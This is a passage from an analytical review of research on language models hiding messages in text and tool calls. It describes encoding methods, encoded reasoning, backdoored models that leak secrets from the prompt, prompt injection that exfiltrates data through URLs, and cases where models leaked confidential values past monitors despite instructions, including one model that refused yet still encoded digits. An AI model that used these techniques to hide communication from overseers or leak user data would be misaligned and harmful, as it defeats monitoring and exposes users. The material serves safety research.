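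For eight digits, the main sweep in *NEST* gives Opus 4.5 an exact-match rate of 54%, while the abstract of the ICML version gives 100%, because the two figures cover different sequences. The main sweep mixes sequences of single-digit numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, with sequences of longer numbers, such as 12, 15, 18, 21. Both examples take eight sentences. The 100% covers only the single-digit sequences, so all the model's mistakes at this length must have come from the two-digit ones. If half the trials were of each kind, the model got only about 8% of the two-digit sequences exactly right.

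How many bits this represents depends on what the receiver knows. Eight independent digits would carry 26.6 bits. But the numbers in each sequence rise by a constant step, and eight single digits can only do that if the step is one and the count starts at 0, 1 or 2. For a receiver who knows this, there are three possible sequences, or 1.6 bits. Four two-digit numbers with a constant step allow 1,305 sequences, or about 10 bits. The regularity may also explain why Opus 4.5 did better on eight single digits than on four, where it scored 77%, since four digits can also rise in steps of two or three.

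The perfect score shows more control over writing than 1.6 bits suggests. Karpov shuffled the letters, so the model had to begin eight sentences with eight different letters in an order it couldn't have practised. There are about 1.8 million such orders, or 20.8 bits. A model with that much control could probably encode a less predictable payload too, although the failures with two-digit numbers show that the control doesn't extend to every sequence of the same length.

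The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received only the question and the answer, with no indication of which method to look for. It flagged about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit texts. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers also rose with each newer Claude Opus model, from 43% for Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.2 refused in roughly half of its trials, which complicates the trend. In 6 of its 644 trials, it refused but still encoded part of the sequence, so an operator can't treat a refusal as proof that the text contains no hidden information. In one of these trials, it wrote that it couldn't help with hidden encoding instructions, then discussed sushi and encoded six of the eight digits in the openings of its later sentences.

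The first letters of sentences are of little use for hiding a message in a search query, which rarely contains a sentence. In a small screening test, *NEST* also tried the first letter of every word, a method that could fit in a query. GPT-5.4 matched 98% of the characters in a given number, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 65% and Haiku 4.5 matched 14%, with only five samples per model. However, the models were writing whole answers, and a query leaves less choice of words. No model could reliably encode numbers in the spacing between words or in invisible characters.

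### Working out the secret while writing

In all these tests, the experimenter gives the model the message to hide. A model with its own aims would have to decide what to send and encode it while still doing its assigned task. If that took several steps of reasoning and someone was reading its output, it might also have to hide the reasoning in text whose real content a reader can't see. This encoded reasoning is much harder for current models than embedding a known message.

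*NEST* used arithmetic, equations and mazes to test whether models could hide their working from a monitor. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve when it wrote out the steps but not when it had to answer at once. The model then had to answer an unrelated question and hide its working in the first letters of its sentences. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering at once and after writing 400 full stops. The full stops give a model extra computation without letting it write anything down, so a problem it can solve that way doesn't need hidden working.

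None of the five models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) could do it reliably. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and problem type, and zero for most. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 128 problems with full stops but not with hidden working, and the reverse never happened. The newer Opus 4.7 refused even to encode a given message, so its ability remains unknown.

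An earlier study, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), tested how well ten models could reason in 28 ciphers, without requiring the text to look innocent. *NEST* summarises the result as strong evidence that models lose accuracy when they reason in any cipher that isn't trivial. Hiding the cipher inside a sensible answer is an additional requirement, so it is unsurprising that models fail at it.

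In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) repeated the comparison in July 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hidden problem was a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and ten moves rearrange the cups. The model records the ball's position after each move in the formatting of an unrelated answer. When the researchers supplied the positions, several models recorded them accurately without arousing the monitor's suspicion. Gemini got 87% of them right by formatting whole sentences. Ten positions among five cups could carry 23 bits, but at 87% accuracy only about a quarter of the messages would be error-free, if errors are independent.

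When the models had to work out the positions themselves, they typically recorded the first few correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models tracked the first few moves internally and merely wrote down the results. To go further, a model would have to read back the position it had just hidden and use it to calculate the next one, while also writing sensible text. No model solved the shell game more often when it could hide its working than when it wrote no working at all. GPT-5.5 did improve when it could write the positions openly as a string of code words, which suggests some progress since Guo, Sleight and Roger's tests.

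GPT-5.5 succeeded in hiding its working in a different cover task. It was asked to find a good way to pack a bag by trying 24 random selections of items, and it could record one bit in each selection by including or leaving out the first item. The hidden problem was to track the state of a switch through 24 instructions to flip it or leave it. GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 states correctly and gave the right final state 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything and 50% expected from guessing. The eight other models failed, including Claude Sonnet 5, which took part only in this test because Claude models often refused the other tests.

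Schulz and colleagues attribute the success to the cover task. A random selection of items is supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can base its choices on the hidden problem without making the answer worse. In ordinary prose, each word also has to fit the sentence. They point out that the records of AI agents are full of similar choices, such as variable names in code. Tool-call arguments contain them too, such as made-up file names and random identifiers. Schulz and colleagues also found that training makes encoded reasoning possible on some harder cover tasks, although it takes far longer to learn than embedding a message.

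### How much protection the difficulty gives

Models' weakness at encoded reasoning gives little protection against simple leaks. The user's home city, for example, is already in the conversation, and sending it doesn't take ten steps of hidden reasoning. Once a model has the payload and a code, it only has to encode the payload, which models do well. Hidden calculation would matter more if the model also had to encrypt the payload or keep its word choices at their normal frequencies over many calls.

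A model may also be able to plan a hidden message in private reasoning. *NEST* and Schulz and colleagues switched this reasoning off to test whether the visible text alone was enough. Tailor and colleagues left it on, so their senders could work out a binary string and choose the words for it before starting the answer. Many products let a model reason privately before it calls a tool. An operator who reads that reasoning may see the plan even when the argument looks normal, but if nobody reads it, the model can prepare the payload there without having to hide the plan.

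Newer models can solve problems with less written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

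A model that can calculate this much internally could work out a payload and its encoding before it starts writing, and would then only have to embed a known message. GPT-6 Astra may not be able to solve a problem silently while composing a natural answer to something else, which is harder than solving it silently alone. The hidden-message tests described here stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so they probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

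## Tests of models trained to hide a message

A test that tells a model to hide a message can also understate what the model can do. The model may refuse, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in *NEST*, misread the rule, or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). A test that varies only the prompt therefore gives a lower bound on capability, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out. The bound also depends on the set-up. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, leading models couldn't get short messages past a monitor under standard conditions, but they could when they had a private scratchpad and an agreed code.

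Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers give the model examples of correct answers and adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. A few examples can be enough to bring out an ability that a model was hiding, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, researchers score the model's own attempts and adjust the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method needs no example answers, but the model has to produce a successful attempt before training can reinforce it.

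With enough examples, fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill rather than revealing one it already had. If a model can hide messages after training on 400,000 examples, this shows that someone could train a model to do so, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the original model could do so without that training.

### Codes made of word choices

*StegoBench* (2026) collects 18 published schemes for hiding bits in text and tests which of them models can learn by supervised fine-tuning. Training worked when each bit was encoded in a local choice of words, and two schemes did best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes the Shirali scheme as choosing between British and American variants, such as "tumour" and "tumor". The Chang and Clark scheme swaps synonyms after checking that the replacement fits the words around it. Trained models got between 0.2% and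 1.7% of the hidden bits wrong with the Shirali scheme, and between 0.7% and 3.2% with the Chang and Clark scheme. If the errors are independent, a 32-bit message would arrive intact 58–94% of the time with British and American variants and 35–80% of the time with synonyms.

Schemes that hide bits in the structure of the text, or that need control over the whole distribution of words, were far less reliable. Several schemes that generate text from scratch collapsed during training. The difficulty of controlling the distribution is somewhat reassuring for monitoring based on word counts, because perfectly secure methods depend on that control. On the schemes that models could learn at all, small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones.

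The skill should carry over to tool calls, since choosing between two spellings works the same way in a search query as in an essay, but most of the capacity is lost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* notes that only words with a valid variant in their context can carry hidden information. The query `CCR8 tumour drug trials` has one word with British and American spellings, so the choice of spelling can encode at most one bit.

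### Training without a code to copy

In *StegoBench*, the researchers supplied the code. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) also tried training models without supplying a code, and compared this training with prompting.

In the prompted part, commercial models hid payloads under several kinds of prompt, some of which let the two sides coordinate first by exchanging messages. The score was undetected accuracy, which counts a message only if it is recovered correctly and the monitor misses it. The best result was 65%, with a 24-bit payload. In the trained part, one open model wrote a text meant to carry a message, and another tried to recover the message. The pair started with no agreed code, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct decoding. The best accuracy was 60% with 4 bits, where guessing among the 16 possible messages would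 get 6%.

The difference in information conveyed is larger than the difference in success rates. A 24-bit message that arrives 65% of the time conveys about 15 bits on average, and a 4-bit message that arrives 60% of the time conveys about 1.5, assuming the wrong answers are spread evenly. This doesn't mean that training made the models worse, because the trained models were different ones and had to find a code as well as use it. Karpov and colleagues found that giving models an explicit algorithm markedly raised their capacity, and called the models' abilities rudimentary overall.

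A search query with sixteen interchangeable phrasings could carry four bits. The trained pair only had to decode the message correctly, but a search query also has to return the right pages. Training for tool calls would need to reward both, and a code that the pair found for prose could easily make the search worse.

### Leaking a secret from the prompt

A company that doesn't trust outside services with its data can download an open model and run it on its own machines. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could tamper with such a model before publishing it, so that it hides part of what it reads in ordinary-looking answers. The attacker then only has to read a report that the company publishes or an email that the model helped to write.

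Meier and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, a Llama and a Ministral, to hide a four-letter secret in the first 32 tokens of an answer, at one bit per token. The receiver learns 18.8 bits, because only 456,976 such secrets are possible. They call it a 32-bit secret, counting each letter as an 8-bit byte.

Llama transmitted the whole secret correctly 87.4% of the time. The paper's abstract reports this figure for held-out prompts, but its detailed results give it for new secrets in prompts the model had seen in training. When the prompts were also new, the rate fell to 56.1% for Llama and from 78.0% to 59.7% for Ministral. Even on new prompts, Llama got 97.1% of individual bits right, so a failed secret had about two wrong bits on average. An attacker could probably fix many of these errors by adding error correction. Sending the same secret three times and taking a majority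 vote raised Ministral's rate from 78% to 97%.

Other changes did more damage. The secret always had a label in front of it, and when the researchers surrounded both with a long passage of other text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71% (guessing gives 50%). After ordinary further training on about 1,500 examples, no secret arrived intact.

The tampering also made the models worse at their normal work, especially when the format was strict. The fully trained Llama lost 11.3% on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning and nothing on two others. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, Llama lost up to 19.4% and Ministral up to 55.3%. Meier and colleagues suspect that strict formats leave too few tokens to choose from. If so, this method is poorly suited to tool calls, because a parameter or an address leaves even less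 choice than a formatting instruction. Human annotators who knew that some answers came from a tampered model classified about 80% of single answers correctly, often because of odd spelling or capitalization.

Short arguments also limit how much a model can hide. A five-word search query is perhaps ten tokens long, so at one bit per token it can hold one letter and a quarter of the next, even if every token is free to vary. To send the rest, the model would have to remember where it stopped and continue in its next query, which Meier and colleagues didn't train it to do.

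### Better codes, and new kinds of prompt

Anyone who guesses the *TrojanStego* code can read the secrets. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) replaces that code with one that depends on a secret key and on how the model represents words. The new code is harder for an outsider to read and, in most cases, easier for the model to learn. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the share of secrets that arrived intact rose from 17% to 30% for a Llama with 8 billion parameters and from 24% to 43% for a Ministral of the same size. It rose from 9% to 19% for a Llama with 70 billion parameters, which had far fewer examples to learn from. When all the weights were trained, the best model reached 78%.

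Training only on hidden messages lowered the scores of most lightly trained models on standard benchmarks by 10 to 20 percentage points, and those of fully trained Ministral models by more than 30. When Westphal and colleagues made a quarter of the training examples ordinary ones, the drop for lightly trained Ministral models shrank to between 3 and 5 points, and the models still leaked about as well as before.

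They also tested whether the models still hide messages when given a different task. The table shows the percentage of secrets that arrived intact for four models that use the same code.

| Model | Trained on | Wikipedia summaries | Helpful instructions | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, full training | Wikipedia summaries | 75 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 8B, light training | Wikipedia summaries | 48 | 39 | 42 |
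| Ministral 8B, full training | Helpful instructions | 0 | 78 | 61 |
| Llama 8B, light training | Helpful instructions | 0 | 30 | 22 |

Both models that learned from instructions leaked nothing when they summarised a Wikipedia passage, although their training task and summarising both call for ordinary English prose. Search queries and JSON objects differ more from these tasks than the tasks differ from each other, so a model trained to leak in prose probably wouldn't start leaking in its tool calls without further training. An attacker could include tool calls in the training examples. The backdoored agent in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* does send data out through tool calls, but it encodes the data in Base64 and not in its choice of words.

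In a June 2026 follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues hid a larger payload with smaller side effects. They trained five open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide any four keyboard characters, or 26.3 bits of information. Between 37.5% and 61.5% of the secrets arrived intact, and the researchers stopped training once the rate passed about half. Average benchmark scores fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A company that checked a downloaded model only against its published scores could easily attribute a one-point drop to chance.

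### How much training can pack into a token

The leaking models send one bit per token and do not try to keep their wording at its normal frequencies. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) aims for the perfectly secure coupling that carries the most information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a separate program to compute the coupling, whereas here the researchers added a few layers to an existing model and trained those layers to compute it.

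The trained model hides random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so a secret takes about 71 tokens, or a short paragraph. The text isn't quite normal, since a program that compared texts with and without a secret scored the one with the secret higher 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because 12.8% of the hidden bits come out wrong, even ideal error correction would leave only about 57 usable bits out of 128, or 0.8 per token, if the errors are independent.

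At that rate, a ten-token query could carry 8 bits only if its wording were as unconstrained as prose. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) warn that language models' output already tends to have low entropy, which severely limits how much information it can hide. Training can't raise that limit for an argument with only one sensible value.

### Hiding that nobody trained for

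In all of these experiments, somebody wanted the model to hide a message. Training might also produce hiding by accident, if it rewards a result and penalises achieving it openly. Mathew and colleagues reported the earliest evidence of this in *Steganography in Large Language Models* (2024). They used ordinary reinforcement learning and a second method in which the weights stayed fixed and the model learned from feedback in its prompt. They found that hidden communication between models can arise indirectly from such pressure, and that it can survive both a monitor that reads the messages and a program that paraphrases them.

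Later experiments suggest that accidental hiding is harder to produce, and cruder when it does appear. In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to keep track of a coin through a series of flips, and penalised it for writing "Heads", "Tails", "H" or "T". In some runs it began to write other letters instead, such as S and D, although nobody had told it to use a code. It relied on these letters to solve the task, since accuracy fell from 98% to between 50% and 56% when the researchers filled in the first letter themselves. But only one of the three final runs both solved the task and avoided the penalty, even though the researchers had tuned the training to encourage this.

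The model had difficulty finding a code on its own. When the prompt suggested writing "Sun" for "Heads" and "Moon" for "Tails", it learned the code quickly and consistently. On a multiplication task, it never developed a real code. It wrote "times" when the researchers banned the multiplication sign, then found other ways to write multiplication as they banned more strings. In a logic puzzle, it misspelled the banned word. A person reading along would have understood all of this, but the monitor only filtered for exact strings.

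A fuller study that used these results, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), found that a model can extend the substitutions to names it had never seen penalised. Its monitor was also only a string filter. The studies used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't show what encoding a large model would learn in a long training run, or whether that encoding would also get past a monitor that understands language.

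These substitutions suit short arguments much better than a code that needs 32 tokens. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find restaurants and penalises every search query that names the user's city. The agent still needs the right results, so it might learn to write "Bay Area" for "San Francisco". The new query would be just as short and work as well without triggering the penalty, but the search company would still learn roughly where the user lives.

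## Whether two models can settle on a code without being given one

Anyone who reads English knows roughly where the "Bay Area" is, but an arbitrary code, such as "clinical" for 0 and "drug" for 1, works only if the receiver knows it too. In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the code into the prompts or trained the models to use one. A model in ordinary use has had no such instructions or training, so it and its receiver would first have to agree on a code.

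### Who could read a hidden message

The receiver of a tool-call argument could be an outsider's server, another agent, or a later run of the same model.

An outsider who runs a website can choose the code himself, so no agreement is needed. With prompt injection, he can write the code into the planted instructions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less conspicuous method, in which a site offers the agent several links on different topics and records which one it opens. With four links, the site's owner correctly inferred what the agent was looking for in 93.8% of the trials that produced a request. The choice reveals up to two bits about the user's task, although the model isn't hiding anything and just follows the link that looks most useful.

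When a company has several models working on one job, one model can call another the way it calls any other tool. The second model then receives the argument as a message and may learn from it.

A later run of the same model can receive only what the system keeps, such as a file or a saved memory. In *StegoMemory*, a model hid a made-up credential in an ordinary answer, the memory software processed and saved the answer, and a decoder searched the text that a later session retrieved. The decoder recovered the exact credential in 20.1% of 14,000 trials. The researchers had specified the encoding and built the decoder to match, so this figure measures how well a known code survives storage. It provides little evidence about whether two sessions would come up with the same code.

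### What the two sides have to work out

Game theorists study this problem with signaling games. A sender sees the state of the world and picks a message, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees only the message and picks an action, and both players score if the action fits the state. With two states and two messages there are two perfect codes, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains, and either works as long as both players use it. With four states and four messages there are 4! = 24 perfect codes. If each player picks one of them at random, they have a one-in-four chance of agreeing on what a given message means, which is no better than guessing.

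Feedback can help them agree. Suppose the sender has settled on one of the 24 codes, and after each guess the receiver learns only whether that guess was right. Identifying the code takes log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so no strategy is guaranteed to identify the code in fewer than five rounds. For 64 states and 64 messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of 296 rounds.

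Learning from success alone can also stop short of a perfect code. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) analysed players who become more likely to repeat whatever has scored before. They proved that the expected score rises and then settles, but not always at the maximum. With four states, for example, the players may end up using one message for two of the states and two messages for a third. They are then right 75% of the time and can stay at that level permanently.

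### Learning from one bit a round

In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game of this kind. The sender saw a short public report, four summaries of it with the same meaning, and a secret value from 0 to 3. Its instructions were to keep the value confidential and choose the most suitable summary. The receiver read the chosen summary and picked one of four actions, and the pair scored a point if the action matched the secret value.

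The researchers told both models to maximise the team's score but not how the score was calculated. After each round, each model learned only whether the pair had scored. The summaries appeared in a new order every time, so a summary's position in the list couldn't serve as a code. The models' weights and instructions stayed fixed, and each model could learn only from a record of its own earlier rounds.

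Dineen and colleagues tested nine pairings of models, each over 15 games of 24 rounds. Six pairings finished above chance. The best was two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 95%, where guessing would give 25%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol did well above chance when Sonnet sent and Sol received, but stayed at chance with the roles swapped because Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

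The feedback was essential. In a separate set of 20 games between copies of Sol, accuracy reached 54% after eight rounds. The researchers then continued each game in two versions, one with feedback and one without. By round 24, accuracy was 88% with feedback and 58% without it. In another comparison, pairs that kept their records reached 95%. Accuracy was 25% when the receiver's record was erased throughout the game, and 39% when the sender's was.

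A four-sentence code isn't hard for a receiver to learn. A simple program that tries different values for each sentence and remembers what worked would reach 71% after eight rounds and 99% after 24, provided the sender sticks to its code. The sender's behaviour is more surprising. Although it was instructed to keep the value confidential, it came to choose different sentences for different values, consistently enough for the receiver to work out the values.

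### When the sender writes its own message

In the main experiment, the sender wrote its own text. It played an investigator at a security company who knew which of a customer's four network connections was malicious. The receiver played the customer's response agent and had to block one connection. The sender had to summarise a fixed public report in one sentence of 12 to 20 words, without digits or forbidden words, and keep its finding confidential. A monitor saw the report and the sentence, but not the finding or any earlier rounds. It had instructions to block disclosures, codes and anything the report didn't support.

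Trying out each sentence separately no longer works, because the sender can word its summary in countless ways. Dineen and colleagues calculate that with a trillion possible messages, a receiver that learns each one separately would still be at 25% after 24 rounds. The receiver has to learn which features of the wording go with which finding and apply that to new sentences.

Five models each played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds, and Sol was always the receiver and the monitor. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in 160 final checks per sender, followed by the percentages in two control conditions. In one, the researchers replaced the sender's update with the same standard reply for every finding. In the other, they kept the update but removed the receiver's record of earlier rounds. The last column shows the share of updates that passed the monitor and the format rules.

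| Sender | Original update | Standard reply | No record | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2 | 20.6 | 26.9 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 10 |

At 98.8% accuracy, each of Sol's updates conveys about 1.9 of the two bits needed to identify one of four connections, if the errors are spread evenly. The standard reply brought the receiver back to near chance, so the information was in the sender's wording. The other control shows that the receiver needed experience with the sender to read it. The researchers also swapped in updates that Sol had written for a different finding, and in all 160 decisions the receiver blocked the connection that the swapped update pointed to.

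Given only its latest eight rounds, the receiver still got 95.6% of the same checks right when Sol was the sender and 96.2% when Terra was.

The other senders' scores don't rank the models by skill. Sonnet's 3.8% is below chance because a blocked update counts as a failure, and 90% of its final updates were blocked. The receiver correctly read six of the 16 that got through. In the sentence-choice game, which had no monitor, the same pair, Sonnet and Sol, scored between 49% and 65% in three batches of 30 games. Sol, the only receiver, may also be better at reading models from its own family than at reading Claude. Opus clearly passed information in three of its ten games. In one of those, it used the initials of adjectives, which the receiver could mostly read without any record of earlier rounds.

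### What the monitor passed, and why

The monitor approved all 320 final updates from Sol and Terra. Dineen and colleagues later checked them against the public report and set aside 92 that either made claims beyond the report, some only slightly, or spelled the name of the connection in the initials of the opening words. The monitor should have blocked at least the clearer cases. The remaining 228 are stronger evidence, because a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with them. The receiver identified the finding from 220 of these when it had its record, and from 63 when it did not.

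A monitor that judges one sentence at a time is like a receiver with no record of earlier rounds, and one with access to those rounds might do better. For the sentence-choice games between Sonnet and Sol, the researchers wrote a simple decoder that used only the receiver's past successes. It decoded 61% of the final messages correctly, compared with 65% for the receiver.

Nobody told the senders to hide a message, so this experiment comes closer to measuring propensity than tests such as *NEST* do. However, the sender's instructions conflicted. It knew that the team scored only if the receiver blocked the malicious connection, but it was also supposed to keep the receiver from learning which connection that was. The team could beat chance only if the sender passed the finding on. A sender could also develop a code without planning to, by reusing wording that had scored before with the same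 finding. The accuracy figures can't distinguish a planned code from an unplanned one.

The result also depends on the set-up. In an earlier confidential study, only two of 20 games between copies of Sol produced a working code, meaning accuracy was at least 75% and fell sharply in the control conditions. Dineen and colleagues used that study as the starting point for the incident game. All ten incident games between copies of Sol finished above chance. The sender in the incident game also had more to learn from than in the sentence-choice game, because it saw which connection the receiver had blocked.

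### Rewriting the messages

Dineen and colleagues also had a separate copy of Sol paraphrase the updates before the receiver saw them. Paraphrasing only at the end, after the pairs had established a code, reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. When the paraphrasing started in the first round, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate, but more slowly. They finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while matching games without paraphrasing all reached 100%.

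Some of the information may have survived because the paraphraser changed facts as well as wording. In the three games it rewrote throughout, both versions of the update agreed with the report and with each other in only ten of the 48 final checks. The receiver got nine of those ten right, so changed facts in the current message can't be the whole explanation, though ten cases is a small sample.

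### Codes that both sides would think of anyway

Two models may not need feedback to settle on a code if one code is more obvious than the others. Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of Sol to match four values to four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers independently chose the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender used this order, a new receiver understood every message before the first round. When the sender used a conflicting order, the receiver got every message wrong at first and needed about eight rounds of feedback to correct itself.

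This kind of agreement extends to much larger codes. With 64 sentences that combined weather, time of day and altitude, separate senders and receivers matched 91% of the time, where chance is 1.6%. Each match on one of 64 values conveys six bits. When the researchers shifted the obvious code by half the list, the receiver started at zero and reached only 3% after 24 rounds. Models learn a large code slowly from feedback, and for 64 messages nearly all the agreement came from what they already had in common. However, the instructions in these tests openly asked the models to coordinate on a one-to-one code. The incident game had no obvious order of this kind, and accuracy there began at about chance.

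*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in a stronger model. Dellinger (2026) covered the study for Gizmodo in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short messages and asked it to hide each one in a drawing, without saying how. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that specifies the position, size and colour of every shape. A new session of Fable then saw only the finished picture. It recovered 39 of the 50 messages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. That gap is too small to show that Astra is better at reading the messages.

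Fable often made similar choices. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it encoded letters in the heights of similar objects, and 23 of those pictures showed a city skyline at night. The readers had no agreed scheme, but according to Dellinger, they were told to look for a hidden message and could analyse the picture with Python. They could try different readings until the letters formed English words. They couldn't confirm a random password this way, so the success rate for passwords could well be lower.

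Two models that share no key have to use a code the receiver can work out, so a monitor can work it out too. Astra read Fable's pictures even though different companies had trained the two models. In practice, the monitor first needs a reason to look for a hidden message. Dellinger mentions a user who had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they found the message in a published example.

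A feedback code like the one in the incident game is harder for an outsider to read, because it depends on a history that only the two partners have. A secret key would also keep outsiders from reading the message, but both sides would need the same key and exactly the same method. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with code and search tools could build working schemes, but that agreeing on one without contact was harder.

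### How closely tool use resembles the game

The incident game is a good model of one agent repeatedly calling another. Such agents share a task, may both keep a record of earlier exchanges, and usually both find out whether the work succeeded. Eight rounds of memory, a small number for agents that work together over days, were enough for the models to use an established code.

Web search offers much less. A search engine returns pages according to the ordinary meaning of the query, so the model cannot tell from the results whether anyone has understood a hidden bit. Without such feedback, the sentence-choice pairs stopped improving. A website's operator could provide feedback and try to train a visiting agent in a code, because the text an agent reads on one page influences its next request, as Liang and colleagues found in all four agents they examined. But the same agent would have to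 return many times with its memory intact, whereas its choice among four links can reveal up to two bits on the first visit.

Tool calls also change subject constantly. In the incident game, the report was the same in all 60 rounds, so the receiver could look for differences in wording without allowing for differences in topic. Dineen and colleagues ran one version in which the public text varied among four similar inspection reports. All seven games produced a working code, and the receiver read 107 of the 112 final messages correctly. But the sender in that version had permission to signal, and four inspection reports are far more alike than a day's search queries. A typical query is also much shorter than the 12 to 20 words available to the senders.

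A code learned in this way is specific to the pair that developed it. When the researchers gave a receiver the record from a different game between Sonnet and Sol, it decoded only 33% of the messages correctly. A model that starts each conversation with an empty history would have to rebuild its code each time, and most conversations don't contain dozens of similar calls to the same partner. Reinforcement learning could remove that obstacle by storing a code in the weights, so that two copies of a model could use it from the start of a new conversation.

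## Experiments in which the tool call carries the data

In the experiments on model pairs, one model hid information in sentences it wrote to another. A smaller group of studies measures what data leaves in the tool calls themselves, mostly in web addresses and search queries. Most of these studies are by security researchers testing whether an outsider could steal data through an agent, so the outsider usually decides what data leaves and in what form, and the model only carries out the plan.

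### Instructions planted in a link preview

Many assistants automatically fetch a page's title and description when a link appears in a conversation. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use such a preview to make an agent send out private data. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from 2024, and the user always asked it to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction to add a secret from the conversation to another address and open it. The researchers ran the attacker's server and logged every request to it, so they could measure what left the system without relying on the agent's answer.

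They placed the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 runs. In 423 of them (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. No request reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw gave no sign of the leak.

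The 88.1% is the share of runs in which a request arrived, whether or not it contained the secret. When the model had to send the secret whole, requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs, and in 232 the first request contained secret data. When it had to send the secret in four pieces, requests arrived in 185 of 240 runs, but in only 63 did the first request contain any part of the secret. Lan and colleagues present this drop as a gain in stealth, but their measure counts even a fragment, so the drop more likely shows that a small model often failed to follow a complicated instruction. Their figure for the first three requests (15.8%) is lower than their figure for the first request alone (26.3%), which is impossible under their definition. They define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived, but their tables give no value for it.

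The paper doesn't give the payload's size in bits, but its example key has 20 characters, or 160 bits at one byte per character. The attacker chose plain text as the format, so anyone who read the requests would have seen the secret, but nobody inspected them in the main runs.

In a separate comparison with 30 runs per defence, a warning in the system prompt reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%, and labelling web content as untrusted made no difference. A rule that allowed requests only to approved domains stopped every leak, although the model still attempted a leak in every run.

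With a content filter for random-looking strings in place, the model reportedly never tried to leak anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitored this way. But the filter, as they describe it, checks a request after the model has written it, so the model had no way of knowing about the filter. The example key would also have passed the filter's stated rule. Something else in the set-up probably differed, so the result is poor evidence that a model notices monitoring and adapts to it.

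Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Liang and colleagues tried a dictated leak of this kind on agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it succeeded only 0.38% of the time. The two attacks differed, so the models may not account for the whole gap, but the 88% figure can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

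### A model that someone trained to leak

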